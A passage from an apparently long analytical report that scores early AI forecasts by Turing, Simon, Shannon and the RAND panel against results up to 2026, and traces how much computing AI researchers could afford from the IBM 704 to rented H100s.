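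More recent evidence suggests that extra time doesn't always help judges. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026 with no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because it had seen much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs sharply from the written language. They let the model write its own role prompt and told it to match the length of the human's answers. Of the 36 judges, 17 (47%) gave a correct final verdict, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few judges, the true rate of correct verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 63%, but even the top of that range is below Turing's 70%.

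Segersven and Henttonen also recorded how the judges reached each decision. Those who relied on language, especially slang, were wrong more often than right, because they assumed that only a person would write colloquial Finnish. Questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models worked better, but judges used them in only 24 of 178 rounds.

Speech is still harder to imitate than typing. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people correctly classified 73% of spoken dialogues overall and 84% of those between a person and a machine. This doesn't affect the score, since Turing's game uses written messages.

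Turing's other dated forecast was that by 2000 people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Nobody has a count that would settle whether he was right. In *Herbert A. Simon*, an interview for *Omni* magazine, Stewart (1994) asked Simon whether computers think, and he replied, "My computers think all the time." But Simon then had to defend the idea for much of the interview, which suggests that people still expected to be contradicted six years before the deadline.

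### The storage Turing expected

A typical home computer in 2000 had 64 or 128 megabytes of memory, close to the 125 megabytes Turing had asked for, and its hard disk held about a hundred times as much. Large laboratories had passed Turing's figure long before, with machines such as the Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985, which had more than 10^10 bits (1,250 megabytes) of memory. The hardware therefore arrived early, but no program in 2000 could use it to play the imitation game as he had predicted.

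Most developers keep the size of their models secret, including OpenAI for GPT-4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2. LLaMa-3.1-405B, from the American company Meta, is an exception. It has 405 billion parameters, and at the usual 16 bits each they take up

4.05 × 10^11 × 16 = 6.5 × 10^12 bits,

or 810 gigabytes. That is about 6,500 times Turing's figure. Engineers can compress parameters to 4 bits each at some cost in quality, but the model would still be about 1,600 times too big. A network that fits into 10^9 bits has about 62 million parameters at 16 bits, or 250 million at 4 bits.

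Turing was probably wrong to assume that the game would need only a small fraction of the lowest figure he cited for the whole brain. On a logarithmic scale, the LLaMa model, at 6.5 × 10^12 bits, falls near the middle of the range he cited. The game may not require that many bits, since Meta built the model for many other purposes and nobody has established how small a model could be and still meet the forecast.

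Turing was also wrong that computers were already fast enough, at least for this kind of program. A network like LLaMa performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, or about 8 × 10^11 in total, for each word fragment it produces. The Manchester computer Turing worked with in 1950 carried out fewer than a thousand instructions per second, so it would have needed more than 25 years to produce a single fragment.

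### Simon's own verdict

When Stewart asked about the field's rosy predictions, Simon went through his four from 1957 and said three had come true within ten years. He conceded only the chess prediction, which he said would take 40 years instead of 10. Deep Blue won three years later, in line with that revised estimate. Simon explained the miss by saying he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which had not happened. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an exchange of emails, he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

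The claim that three of the four predictions came true depends on reading the criteria generously. The prediction about mathematics is the easiest to check.

### An important new theorem

Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem by 1967. Simon did not tell Stewart which theorem he had in mind. The theorems their program proved were not new, since they came from *Principia Mathematica*, a work of logic that Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had published more than forty years earlier.

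In a famous 1976 proof, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to show that four colours are enough to colour any map without two neighbouring regions matching. They reduced the problem to 1,834 configurations and had a program check each one, according to *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (Cook, 2026). The theorem is important, but Appel and Haken worked out the strategy themselves and used the computer for the calculations.

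The earliest defensible date is 1996, when McCune (1996) announced in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* that a program called EQP had answered a question about Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The question, which grew out of work from 1933, was whether every structure that obeys a certain short set of equations is a Boolean algebra. EQP found the proof by combining equations to derive new ones, but there are too many combinations to try them all. In an example from *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004), two short expressions could be matched in 1,044,569 ways, and a rule in EQP cut these to 139. The rule could have discarded the only route to the proof, but in practice it made the search manageable.

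Hurd calls the Robbins proof the first time a computer found a checkable proof of a theorem that had defeated mathematicians. *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times*, from McCune's laboratory at Argonne, was more modest. It objected to the newspaper's statement that computers had previously proved only easy conjectures, and said that the Robbins theorem had a few theoretical applications and no known practical ones. The result was new, but few mathematicians would call it important.

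Results in 2026 removed that doubt. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations of fluid flow, and Williams reports that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one on 20 November. On 6 October OpenAI published a large collection of further results. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem, while Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a count of 377 results, most from a single prompt. The two counts may use different units. Spencer, in *AI solves 50 year old maths problem … in one hour!*, describes a two-page proof in graph theory, the study of networks, that an AI found in under an hour from a two-page prompt.

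The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is clearly important. Who discovered it is open to question, because Alpöge, an expert in the field, guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. The October results needed far less guidance, so together the two sets of results satisfy both parts of the prediction, importance and discovery by a machine.

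The Riemann proof is also unusual in that it was verified before anybody understood it. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only computer code in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. The Lean community blog describes the checks. The hypothesis was stated as in a shared library that experts had already vetted, which ruled out a proof of something subtly different. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved matched the library's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Torres notes that these checks do not explain the argument, and mathematicians expect to spend years extracting its ideas.

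### Music and psychology

Simon's case for the music prediction rested on the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata*, both composed with computers at the University of Illinois. He told Stewart that he had played recordings to several professional musicians without saying what they were, and that they found the music aesthetically interesting. Hiding the source was good practice, but the prediction referred to critics and to "considerable aesthetic value", and Simon chose the listeners himself and accepted a weaker judgement. The *Illiac Suite* also predates the ten-year period, since the computer was already composing when Simon gave the speech.

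Stronger evidence came in 1997, when an audience at the University of Oregon heard three pieces in the style of Bach and mistook the one by David Cope's program EMI for the genuine Bach. The listeners were again not critics. Simon and Newell never specified how many critics had to agree, so the music prediction may have come true on time or may still be open.

The psychology prediction failed. Even Simon admitted to Stewart that people could "quibble about the word *most*". Fernand Gobet, a psychologist who had worked with Simon, writes in the obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)* (Gobet, 2001) that Simon was disappointed in his last years to see this style of psychology give way first to connectionism and then to neuroscience. Connectionists, who explain the mind with networks of simple units, also run their theories as programs, so on a generous reading their theories could count in Simon's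 favour. But much of psychology, such as research on personality or social behaviour, has never taken the form of programs or statements about them.

### Shannon's goals for 2001

In 1984 Shannon, one of the Dartmouth organisers, set goals for AI that were much easier to check. He listed four things for programs to achieve by 2001: become world chess champion, have a poem accepted by the *New Yorker*, prove the Riemann hypothesis, and pick stocks well enough to beat the prime rate, the interest rate banks charge their best customers, by 50%. Futility Closet's *Things to Come* (2024) reproduces a passage about these goals from *A Mind at Play*, a 2017 biography by Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman.

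These were goals rather than forecasts, and the biographers describe Shannon as half joking about what would follow from them. The chess and Riemann goals had the same deadline, but the first was met four years early and the second 25 years late. Shannon called the stock-picking goal the most important, but he didn't set a period over which to measure it, and a program can beat almost any rate for a few months by luck. There seems to be no record of the magazine knowingly accepting a poem written by a program.

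By 2026, forecasters had begun to err in the other direction, predicting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis too late. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

### Translation and the rest of the RAND list

Gordon and Helmer arranged the 25 items in RAND's automation forecast by the panel's median date, so an item's position helps to date it. Automatic decision-making by managers is twelfth, with a median of 1979, and a machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests is eighteenth, with a median of 1990. Items above the twelfth were therefore due by 1979, and those between the two were due from 1979 to 1990.

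Predictions that mainly involved storing and finding records were largely accurate. The panel expected direct links between shops and banks to check credit, and automated searches of legal information, by 1979 at the latest. Both were in commercial use during the 1970s. The panel also expected the automation of office work to displace a quarter of the work force by the same date, but this did not happen.

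Translation "with correct grammar" was tenth on the list. From 1977, a Canadian system called METEO translated weather bulletins from English into French. This was arguably an on-time success, but in a very narrow subject with a small vocabulary. General translation took much longer. Google introduced neural networks into its public translation service in 2016, and by 2020 Bauman could list automated translators and grammar assistants as things people already had.

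The IQ item has a clear threshold but no specified test. In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT most of the verbal part of a standard adult IQ test and estimated its score at 155. Full tests also include puzzles with pictures and shapes, which that version of ChatGPT could not process. The prediction was therefore only partly met, 33 years after the panel's median date. The same chatbot often failed at simple reasoning, so such a score can mean little.

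### "Any work that a man can do" in late 2026

The deadline for Simon's 1960 forecast passed in 1980 with machines nowhere near meeting it, and they still haven't. They are closer in some kinds of work than in others.

In desk work, machines now do some tasks better than nearly anyone, but they are much less reliable across a whole job. In the same month that Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees on tasks from its office. One explanation is that a program can check every step of a proof, whereas a good report depends on what the reader needs and on many small judgements that nobody has written down. Someone who focuses on the hardest intellectual tasks could argue that Minsky's 1967 forecast has come true and that few compartments of intellect remain outside the machine's realm, but someone who wants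 to replace an office worker would disagree.

Physical work is further behind. The RAND panel expected robots to come into wide use for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection between 1979 and 1990. Robot vacuum cleaners have been common since the early 2000s, and driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but no robot on sale can walk into an unfamiliar house and clean the kitchen or repair a pipe as a person would. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage over machines in rough surroundings, and that prediction has held up.

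As of December 2026, no system meets Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, so his 1965 and 1970 forecasts both failed. The 1959 report's prediction of a "really useful artificial brain" is harder to judge. ChatGPT was useful to a great many people within months of its release in 2022, but it did not set off the explosion of scientific progress that Good expected from such a machine.

### The three groups in the 1972 survey

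The 27% of Michie's respondents who expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years were wrong, since no machine had reached it by 1992. The 32% who chose 20 to 50 years expected it between 1992 and 2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but it made elementary mistakes and could not carry out long tasks, so this group was almost certainly wrong too, though perhaps by only a few years.

The remaining 42% said more than 50 years, and events have not contradicted them. Their answer would be correct whether human-level machines arrived in 2023 or 2300, so it is little evidence that they understood the problem better than the others. The same applies to the Air Force study group that Licklider cited, which was right about 1980. A forecast that something will not happen soon is easier to get right than one that names a year.

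### Three kinds of miss

The predictions about chess, the theorem, general translation and Turing's imitation game came true, but much later than forecast. The delays have no obvious connection with how far ahead the forecaster looked. Simon and Newell allowed 10 years for chess, which took 40, while Turing allowed 50 years for the imitation game, which took between 64 and 75. Turing's estimate was proportionally much closer, even though he was writing seven years earlier and had almost no programs to learn from.

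Other forecasts were too vague to score. The forecast of music of "considerable aesthetic value", Good's forecast of a useful brain, and Minsky's 1961 statement could each count as a success or a failure depending on the judge. But Simon's forecast about work and Good's about ultraintelligence have not come true under any reasonable reading.

Computers had the storage Turing predicted years before 2000, but he underestimated how much they would need to do what he forecast. The only model of known size that has met his forecast in a controlled test needs thousands of times more storage than he allowed. Most of the other forecasters didn't say how powerful a machine they needed, so it is impossible to tell from their predictions alone whether they misjudged the computers or the problem.

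## How much computing could early AI researchers afford?

Some of the first AI programs ran on the largest computers of their day, but researchers had to share those machines with many other people. In June 1957, five months before Simon's speech, MIT (1957) announced that IBM had installed a model 704 at its new computation centre. The machine was worth $2,742,000 and could do 40,000 additions a second. IBM charged no rent, but MIT's faculty and students had the 704 for only eight hours a day. Other New England colleges had it for another eight, and IBM kept the rest for maintenance, training and its own projects. In eight hours the 704 could do about 1.2 × 10^9 additions, which would take a 1 MIPS machine 19 minutes. MIT planned to use its eight hours to teach the computer chess and Go, but also to work on reactor design and weather prediction.

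Memory was expensive too. MIT planned to enlarge the 704's fast memory from 8,192 words to 32,768. The additional memory, about 110 kilobytes, would cost more than half a million dollars.

### From the IBM 704 to the Sun-3

In the 1960s and 1970s, many AI laboratories used computers from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which sold smaller machines than IBM did. The Computer History Museum's *PDP-1 Price List* (1963) gives a base price of $120,000 for the PDP-1, DEC's first computer. An IBM 7090 cost over $1 million at the time and was more than twice as fast, but the PDP-1 did several times as much work per dollar.

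AI researchers helped shape the machines that followed. According to *The Evolution of the DECsystem 10* (Bell, Kotok et al., 1977), McCarthy and Minsky advised on the design of the PDP-6, which DEC first delivered in 1964. Its designers chose instructions that suited LISP, the language McCarthy had invented for AI programs. DEC then sold three generations of the PDP-6's successor, the PDP-10, with average speeds of 0.38, 0.72 and 1.8 MIPS. The processors cost $150,000, $200,000 and $250,000, and a complete system cost considerably more. Staff at Stanford's AI laboratory did much of the early design work on the fastest of the three, the KL10, and DEC later gave the laboratory one.

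DEC's VAX 11/780, introduced in the late 1970s, ran at 1 MIPS and cost $120,000 to $160,000, according to the Computer History Museum's *VAX 11/780 Computer*. By the mid-1980s, a researcher could have a machine of that speed on a desk. Weiser (1986), in *(relatively) cheap Unix boxes summary*, listed a complete Sun-3 workstation at $13,900, or about $11,100 after the university discount.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) lists prices and speeds for machines going back to the nineteenth century. The table uses those figures, with the last column adjusted for inflation.

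| Machine | Year | Price at the time | MIPS | MIPS per million 1997 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 | 1955 | $2 million | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| PDP-1 | 1960 | $150,000 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| PDP-6 | 1964 | $300,000 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| PDP-10 | 1968 | $500,000 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| PDP-10 (KL10) | 1975 | $500,000 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| VAX 11/780 | 1977 | $200,000 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Sun-3 | 1986 | $10,000 | 2.1 | 145 |
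| Dell 320LX personal computer | 1990 | $2,900 | 12.5 | 3,500 |

The speeds are approximate. Moravec rates the KL10 at 2.3 MIPS in this data and 1.5 in the accompanying essay, while the KL10's designers gave 1.8. Prices depend on how much memory and other equipment they include.

Price-performance rose about 20,000-fold from the PDP-1 to the Dell. From the IBM 7090 of 1959, which delivered 0.023 MIPS per million dollars, the increase was about 150,000-fold. Moravec's round figure for 1960 to 1990 is 100,000-fold. This agrees with the doubling times in the same essay, which are every two years from 1960 to 1980, a factor of about 1,000, and every eighteen months in the 1980s, another factor of 100. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) cites a slower average of one doubling every 2.3 years since the 1940s, which would give about 8,000-fold over thirty years. On any of these estimates, a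 laboratory with a constant computer budget would have had thousands of times more computing power in 1990 than in 1960.

### Thirty years near 1 MIPS

Few laboratories got close to that increase. Moravec argues that the power available to AI programs "barely budged from 1 MIPS" in those three decades because, as computers improved, laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones.

According to Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), the few AI centres of the 1950s had the largest computers of the day because governments and companies expected great things of the field. The first results disappointed them, but after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, the American government kept funding AI research on medium-sized machines in case it produced another surprise. Military support fell sharply as the Vietnam War ended, and the main laboratories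 spent most of the 1970s on PDP-10s. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but more groups shared it, and many of them bought a VAX. Later in the decade, individual researchers got their own workstations. Moravec describes the typical machine's price falling from $10 million to $1 million, then to $100,000 and $10,000, while its speed stayed the same.

In the table, price-performance rose about 28,000-fold between the IBM 704 and the Sun-3. The Sun-3 was 38 times as fast and, after inflation, cost about 1/730 as much (38 × 730 ≈ 28,000). Most of the improvement therefore went into lower prices, as Moravec argues.

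A factor of 38 is still some growth, though. Moravec writes in his essay that the 704 had "a good fraction of a MIPS", but the data appended to it give 0.054 MIPS, close to MIT's 40,000 additions a second. AI machines therefore became more than ten times faster between the late 1950s and the early 1970s, and the flat period runs only from about 1970 to the late 1980s.

Computing per researcher grew during the 1980s, even though the machines were no faster, because researchers moved from shared computers to their own. The PDP-10 was a time-sharing computer, which switched rapidly between users. If twenty people were running programs on the KL10 model, each got an average of 0.09 MIPS, while a researcher with a Sun-3 had 2 MIPS all day. But the largest program that anyone could run in a night did not grow much.

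The laboratories bought cheaper machines, but it is unclear how much this was due to shrinking budgets and how much to preference, because Moravec gives no totals for AI funding. Many researchers were probably glad to have a slow machine of their own instead of a share in a fast one. Moravec also mentions habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough. Faster workstations were on sale before 1990. The Dow Jones News Service's *Sun Microsystems Introduces Sun-4 Series Of Workstations* (1987) reports a rating of 10 MIPS, although Moravec's data put one Sun-4 at only 1.9.

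The standstill ended when computers became so cheap that buyers had little reason to want cheaper ones. In 1990 a basic personal computer supplied 1 MIPS for $1,000. From then on, buyers used each improvement to get more speed, and Moravec puts the power available to a typical AI program at 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998. In the same years programs began to read printed text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. This timing supports the hardware explanation but can't prove it, because researchers were also improving their methods and collecting more data.

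### The typical machine or the largest

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether the speed of progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one available to anyone in the field. If the typical computer sets the pace, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If the largest one does, the 1 MIPS figure is irrelevant, and Moravec needed to show how powerful the largest machines had been.

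The speed of the fastest computer in Moravec's data rose from 1.4 MIPS in 1961 to 824 MIPS in 1985. The Cray-1, a 1976 supercomputer, ran at 150 MIPS and cost $10 million. It was about 65 times as fast as a KL10 and cost 20 times as much.

The program EQP proved the Robbins theorem in 1996. Moravec reports that it ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer, which is about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions. A VAX would have needed nearly five years for the same search, and an IBM 704 about ninety. A Cray-1 could have finished in twelve days if the program had fitted into its memory. With the right program, a computer could have proved the theorem in the late 1970s, but the machine an AI laboratory normally had would have been too slow.

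Moravec replied that AI researchers could rarely use such machines. There were only a handful of supercomputers, mostly in laboratories that designed nuclear weapons or at the National Security Agency, which broke codes. He estimated that the few million dollars spent on AI computers over several decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer, let alone paid for its upkeep. A less important reason was that McCarthy and others thought they did not need so much power, though other researchers were disputing this by 1976. Chess programmers were an exception, because computer companies lent them machines for publicity.

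Some groups tried to get around the price by building special hardware. Bell and colleagues mention a proposal at Carnegie-Mellon University to join 16 to 32 PDP-10 processors into a machine of more than 50 MIPS. According to Moravec, such projects usually took about five years to produce usable hardware and software, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less.

Hanson had mentioned the Connection Machine as a powerful computer that AI researchers did use. It linked thousands of very simple processors in a grid. Moravec had spent a sabbatical in 1992 at its maker, Thinking Machines, trying to run a robot-mapping program on a version with 4,096 processors. The program combined the robot's sensor readings into a map of its surroundings. This required repeatedly lining up two different grids, so the processors spent much of their time passing data to one another. Moravec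 tried half a dozen ways of arranging the work but never got more than about 40 MIPS out of the machine. His desktop workstation ran at 20 MIPS, so two workstations would have done the same job at far less cost and trouble. Moravec said that other users had similar experiences and that the Connection Machines in AI laboratories stood mostly idle, which would mean that the machines' power on paper was a poor measure of the computing researchers could use.

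Hanson suggested giving the equipment to fewer people. Moravec calculated that moving the computers from 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would give each remaining site a hundred times as much computing power. Computers were then doubling in power every year, so this would put those sites about seven years ahead. But Moravec expected the political reaction to cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that the remaining sites would still have ten times the power they had before.

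Moravec used the rate at which computing power grew in the late 1990s. Before 1980, computers took two years to double in power, so a hundredfold concentration of computing power would have equaled about thirteen years of hardware progress. Early AI researchers therefore had more to gain from pooling their machines than researchers did in 1998.

Moravec then set out a simple model in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. Full human performance needs 10^8 MIPS, Moravec's estimate for the brain. The workstation therefore has to become a million times as powerful, which takes about twenty doublings.

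| Researchers kept | Computing power for each | Hardware is sufficient in |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | year 20 |
| 500 | 2 workstations | year 19 |
| 125 | 8 workstations | year 17 |
| 10 | 100 workstations | year 14 |

The model leaves out the salaries of the people dismissed. Spending those on computers too would bring the later dates forward by up to another year. The main assumption is that the remaining researchers make every necessary discovery before the hardware is ready. Moravec did not believe that ten people could do this, because discoveries depend partly on luck and a large field makes more attempts. Hanson replied that a complete model would need to specify how many attempts success requires and how the number of attempts made depends on researchers and machines. Without that, the model could even imply that everyone should stop work until the day the hardware became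 cheap enough, when funders should hire millions of researchers.

By this point Moravec no longer claimed a simple link between computing power and progress. He still held that computing was the "pacing factor" for AI at the time, but accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines. This position is reasonable, and it means that the power of both the largest and the typical machine matters. The largest available machine limits what anyone can demonstrate, so it is the relevant measure for forecasts that a computer will do a particular thing. The typical machine limits how many people can try out ideas, which affects how soon someone finds a method that works.

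Hanson also questioned Moravec's choice of evidence. Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware came from chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided those subjects because they seemed to need too much computing, and had chosen problems they thought were limited mainly by a lack of knowledge. Progress on those problems might not follow hardware at all. Moravec answered that intelligence needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. But when Hanson asked whether faster computers would help people gather that knowledge faster, Moravec did not answer directly.

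### What 10^26 FLOP would have cost

A supercomputer might have been enough to prove the Robbins theorem, but not nearly enough to train a modern language model. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026) estimates what the computation would have cost at three dates. It assumes that training Anthropic's Claude Opus takes about 10^26 FLOP, and it ignores the cost of data and staff and the fact that nobody had the necessary methods.

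The calculation for 1946 uses ENIAC, an early electronic computer built for the US Army. ENIAC cost $487,000 and did about 500 FLOP per second. Running without a break for its nine-year life, or 2.84 × 10^8 seconds, it would have completed

500 × 2.84 × 10^8 = 1.42 × 10^11 FLOP.

Electricity to run ENIAC at 150 kilowatts, at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, adds about $237,000, for a total of $724,000, or $12.3 million in 2026 dollars. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 7 × 10^14 ENIACs and cost roughly $9 × 10^21. MIT FutureTech calculates that this is 70 million times the world's current annual economic output.

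The second machine is Titan, an American supercomputer that was the world's fastest in late 2012. It cost $97 million, including an upgrade, and lasted seven years. Its peak speed was 2.7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, and MIT FutureTech assumes that programs achieved a quarter of that. Over its life, Titan would have supplied about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the job would take 67 Titans. They would cost about $12 billion, including electricity and adjusting for inflation.

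For 2026, the calculation uses Nvidia H100 chips rented at $1.50 an hour each. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 40% of that speed, it completes about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so the job takes 70 million chip-hours and costs about $105 million.

| Year | Hardware | Cost of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 dollars | Fall since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ENIAC | about $9 × 10^21 | – |
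| 2012 | Titan | about $12 billion | about 720 billion-fold |
| 2026 | rented H100s | about $105 million | about 114-fold |

MIT FutureTech mistakenly gives the first fall as 719 trillion-fold. Dividing 8.6 × 10^21 by 1.2 × 10^10 gives 7.2 × 10^11, or about 720 billion. The error carries over into a later claim that the first fall is 6 trillion times as large as the second. The correct figure is about 6 billion.

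The 114-fold fall in price since 2012 partly reflects a change in numerical precision. Titan is rated on 64-bit numbers and the H100 on 16-bit numbers, which take less circuitry to multiply. Neural networks tolerate the lower precision, so the saving is real for AI, but prices fell much less for scientists who needed 64-bit arithmetic.

Early AI researchers had little computing even in total. On the generous assumption that a thousand 1 MIPS machines ran AI programs day and night from 1960 to 1990, they would have carried out about 10^18 instructions altogether. One rented H100 can now do that much in 40 minutes for about a dollar, if an instruction is treated as roughly equal to a FLOP.

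MIT FutureTech concludes that inefficient hardware held AI back for most of its history, more than a lack of ideas or of willingness to spend. The cost figures alone show that no budget in 1946 could have paid to train a model the size of Claude Opus. They don't show that the 1957 forecasts were unachievable for the same reason, because playing chess or proving a theorem takes far less computing.

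### Cheaper hardware and larger budgets

Growth in compute can come from cheaper hardware, larger budgets or both. MIT FutureTech estimates that "investment" in notable AI models grew 1.5-fold a year from 1946 to 2012 and 4.3-fold a year afterwards. It compares these rates with the fall in the cost of computing, as if they measured spending.

MIT FutureTech's two rates look more like growth in total training compute, which already includes the effect of cheaper hardware. Lohn and Musser describe an OpenAI analysis in which the compute used to train leading models doubled about every two years before 2012, or grew about 1.4-fold a year, which is close to the first rate. The second is close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports for leading language models. If so, dividing total growth by the growth in computing per dollar gives the growth in spending.

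| Period | Training compute, yearly growth | Computing per dollar, yearly growth | Implied spending, yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–2012 | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | none |
| 2012–2026 | 4.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.1-fold |

Before 2012, cheaper hardware accounts for all of the growth in training compute, which implies that spending per model did not change. This estimate is uncertain because small differences in yearly growth rates compound over 66 years. If training compute doubled every two years, spending per model fell about 80-fold. A fall would fit Moravec's history, in which AI researchers moved from million-dollar computers to desktop machines.

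After 2012, growth in compute came mostly from larger budgets. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending contributed about three quarters of the growth and cheaper hardware about a quarter. Epoch AI's recent estimates of price-performance and training costs give almost the same split. Lohn and Musser's figures for the 2010s give spending an even larger share. In the analysis they cite, the compute used by record-setting models doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while the computing a dollar bought took three to five years to double.

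Spending that grows 3.1-fold a year increases more than six-million-fold in fourteen years. Developers could sustain that growth only because they started from very small sums. Researchers in 1957 were already using a machine worth $2.7 million, and six million times that is about $16 trillion, more than thirty times the annual output of the American economy at the time.

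## Did anyone at the time think the machines were too small?

Several early researchers suspected that their computers were too small, but the best known of them thought a lack of ideas was the bigger problem. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) mentions that machines were slow, but describes "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have" as the bigger obstacle.

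Researchers discussed the subject again in a 1961 panel that Muehlhauser quotes at length. Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but thought it possible with more memory. He was also willing to bet that a well-programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories, asked how long he would have to wait to find out. Shannon suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages efficiently might require a different type of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single component had a simple job. He expected engineers to make small enough components within a decade, and thought the design would be the hard part.

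In 1963 Shannon wrote that simulated networks of nerve cells had a few thousand cells at most, while the brain had about ten billion by the estimates of the time. He added that even someone with ten billion circuit elements would not know how to connect them.

In 1976 Hans Moravec, a doctoral student working on computer vision in McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford, made the much stronger claim that a shortage of computing power was distorting the whole field. His essay is dated 12 May, and McCarthy filed written comments on it 17 days later.

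### Moravec's calculation

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared human vision with the laboratory's PDP-10, an early model called the KA. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million pixels. In the retina, thin layers of nerve cells apply simple operations to the whole image, such as detecting edges. The part of the brain that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as one of these layers, so Moravec assumed that it applies a thousand operations to each image. The eye processes about ten images a second, which gives

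1,000 × 10 = 10,000 operations on a million-pixel image every second.

For the computer, Moravec chose an operation that subtracts the average brightness of the surrounding area from each pixel. A carefully hand-written program took at least 10 seconds to do this to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. A million-pixel picture is about 16 times as large and would take 160 seconds. The PDP-10 was therefore too slow by a factor of

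10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million.

Moravec then divided this figure by about ten, because a computer might not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture, and rounded the result down to 100,000 PDP-10s. He estimated that programs in interpreted Lisp, the convenient way to write AI software, would need 10 to 100 times as many.

Memory was also a problem, because a million-pixel image at 8 bits per pixel takes up 8 million bits and the PDP-10 held only about 9.4 million.

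The weakest step is the assumption that the rest of the visual system works as intensively as the retina. In the same 1998 exchange as Hanson, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is unusually specialised and a poor guide to the rest of the brain. Moravec agreed that it was not typical, but said the error could go in either direction.

Moravec's essay contains a second estimate, based on how many states a machine can reach in a second. He put the PDP-10 at 10^7 bits per second at most. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion nerve cells that could each switch on or off once per millisecond, or 4 × 10^13 bits per second. The brain's figure is about four million times as large, though Moravec described the ratio as roughly a million. By 1998 he had stopped believing in this method. He told Sandberg that counting how often nerve cells switch is not very useful, because the same amount of switching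 can produce very different amounts of useful computation. The vision estimate is therefore the better of the two, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

Larger computers would not have been fast enough either. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, estimated that the biggest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as the PDP-10 and cost about $10 million each. Even by his lower estimate of the speed needed, they were still a thousand times too slow.

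### Powered flight and brute force

Moravec compared AI with the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but people found it extremely difficult until they had engines that were powerful enough for their weight. With enough power, he wrote, even a shingle will fly. Engineers could then learn aerodynamics faster by building mediocre aeroplanes and improving them than by trying to design a perfect one from first principles. Intelligence had evolved separately in octopuses, birds and mammals, so Moravec thought it could not be impossibly hard to design once the computing power was available.

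Moravec also claimed that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems". A brute-force solution relies on a huge amount of calculation instead of a clever shortcut. He thought researchers lacked the computing power to run these solutions, so they spent their time looking for methods that needed less computation but might not exist. Faster computers would let them test rival methods against each other and improve the best ones.

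The history of flight supports Moravec less well than he suggested. Samuel Langley flew unmanned steam models successfully in 1896, although Moravec gave Langley's steam-powered aircraft as an example of too little power. Langley's full-size aircraft of 1903 had a petrol engine of about 52 horsepower and crashed on both attempts. The Wright brothers flew that December with about 12 horsepower, because they had worked out how to control an aeroplane and had tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Engines had to reach a certain power before anyone could fly, but after that, design mattered more than extra power.

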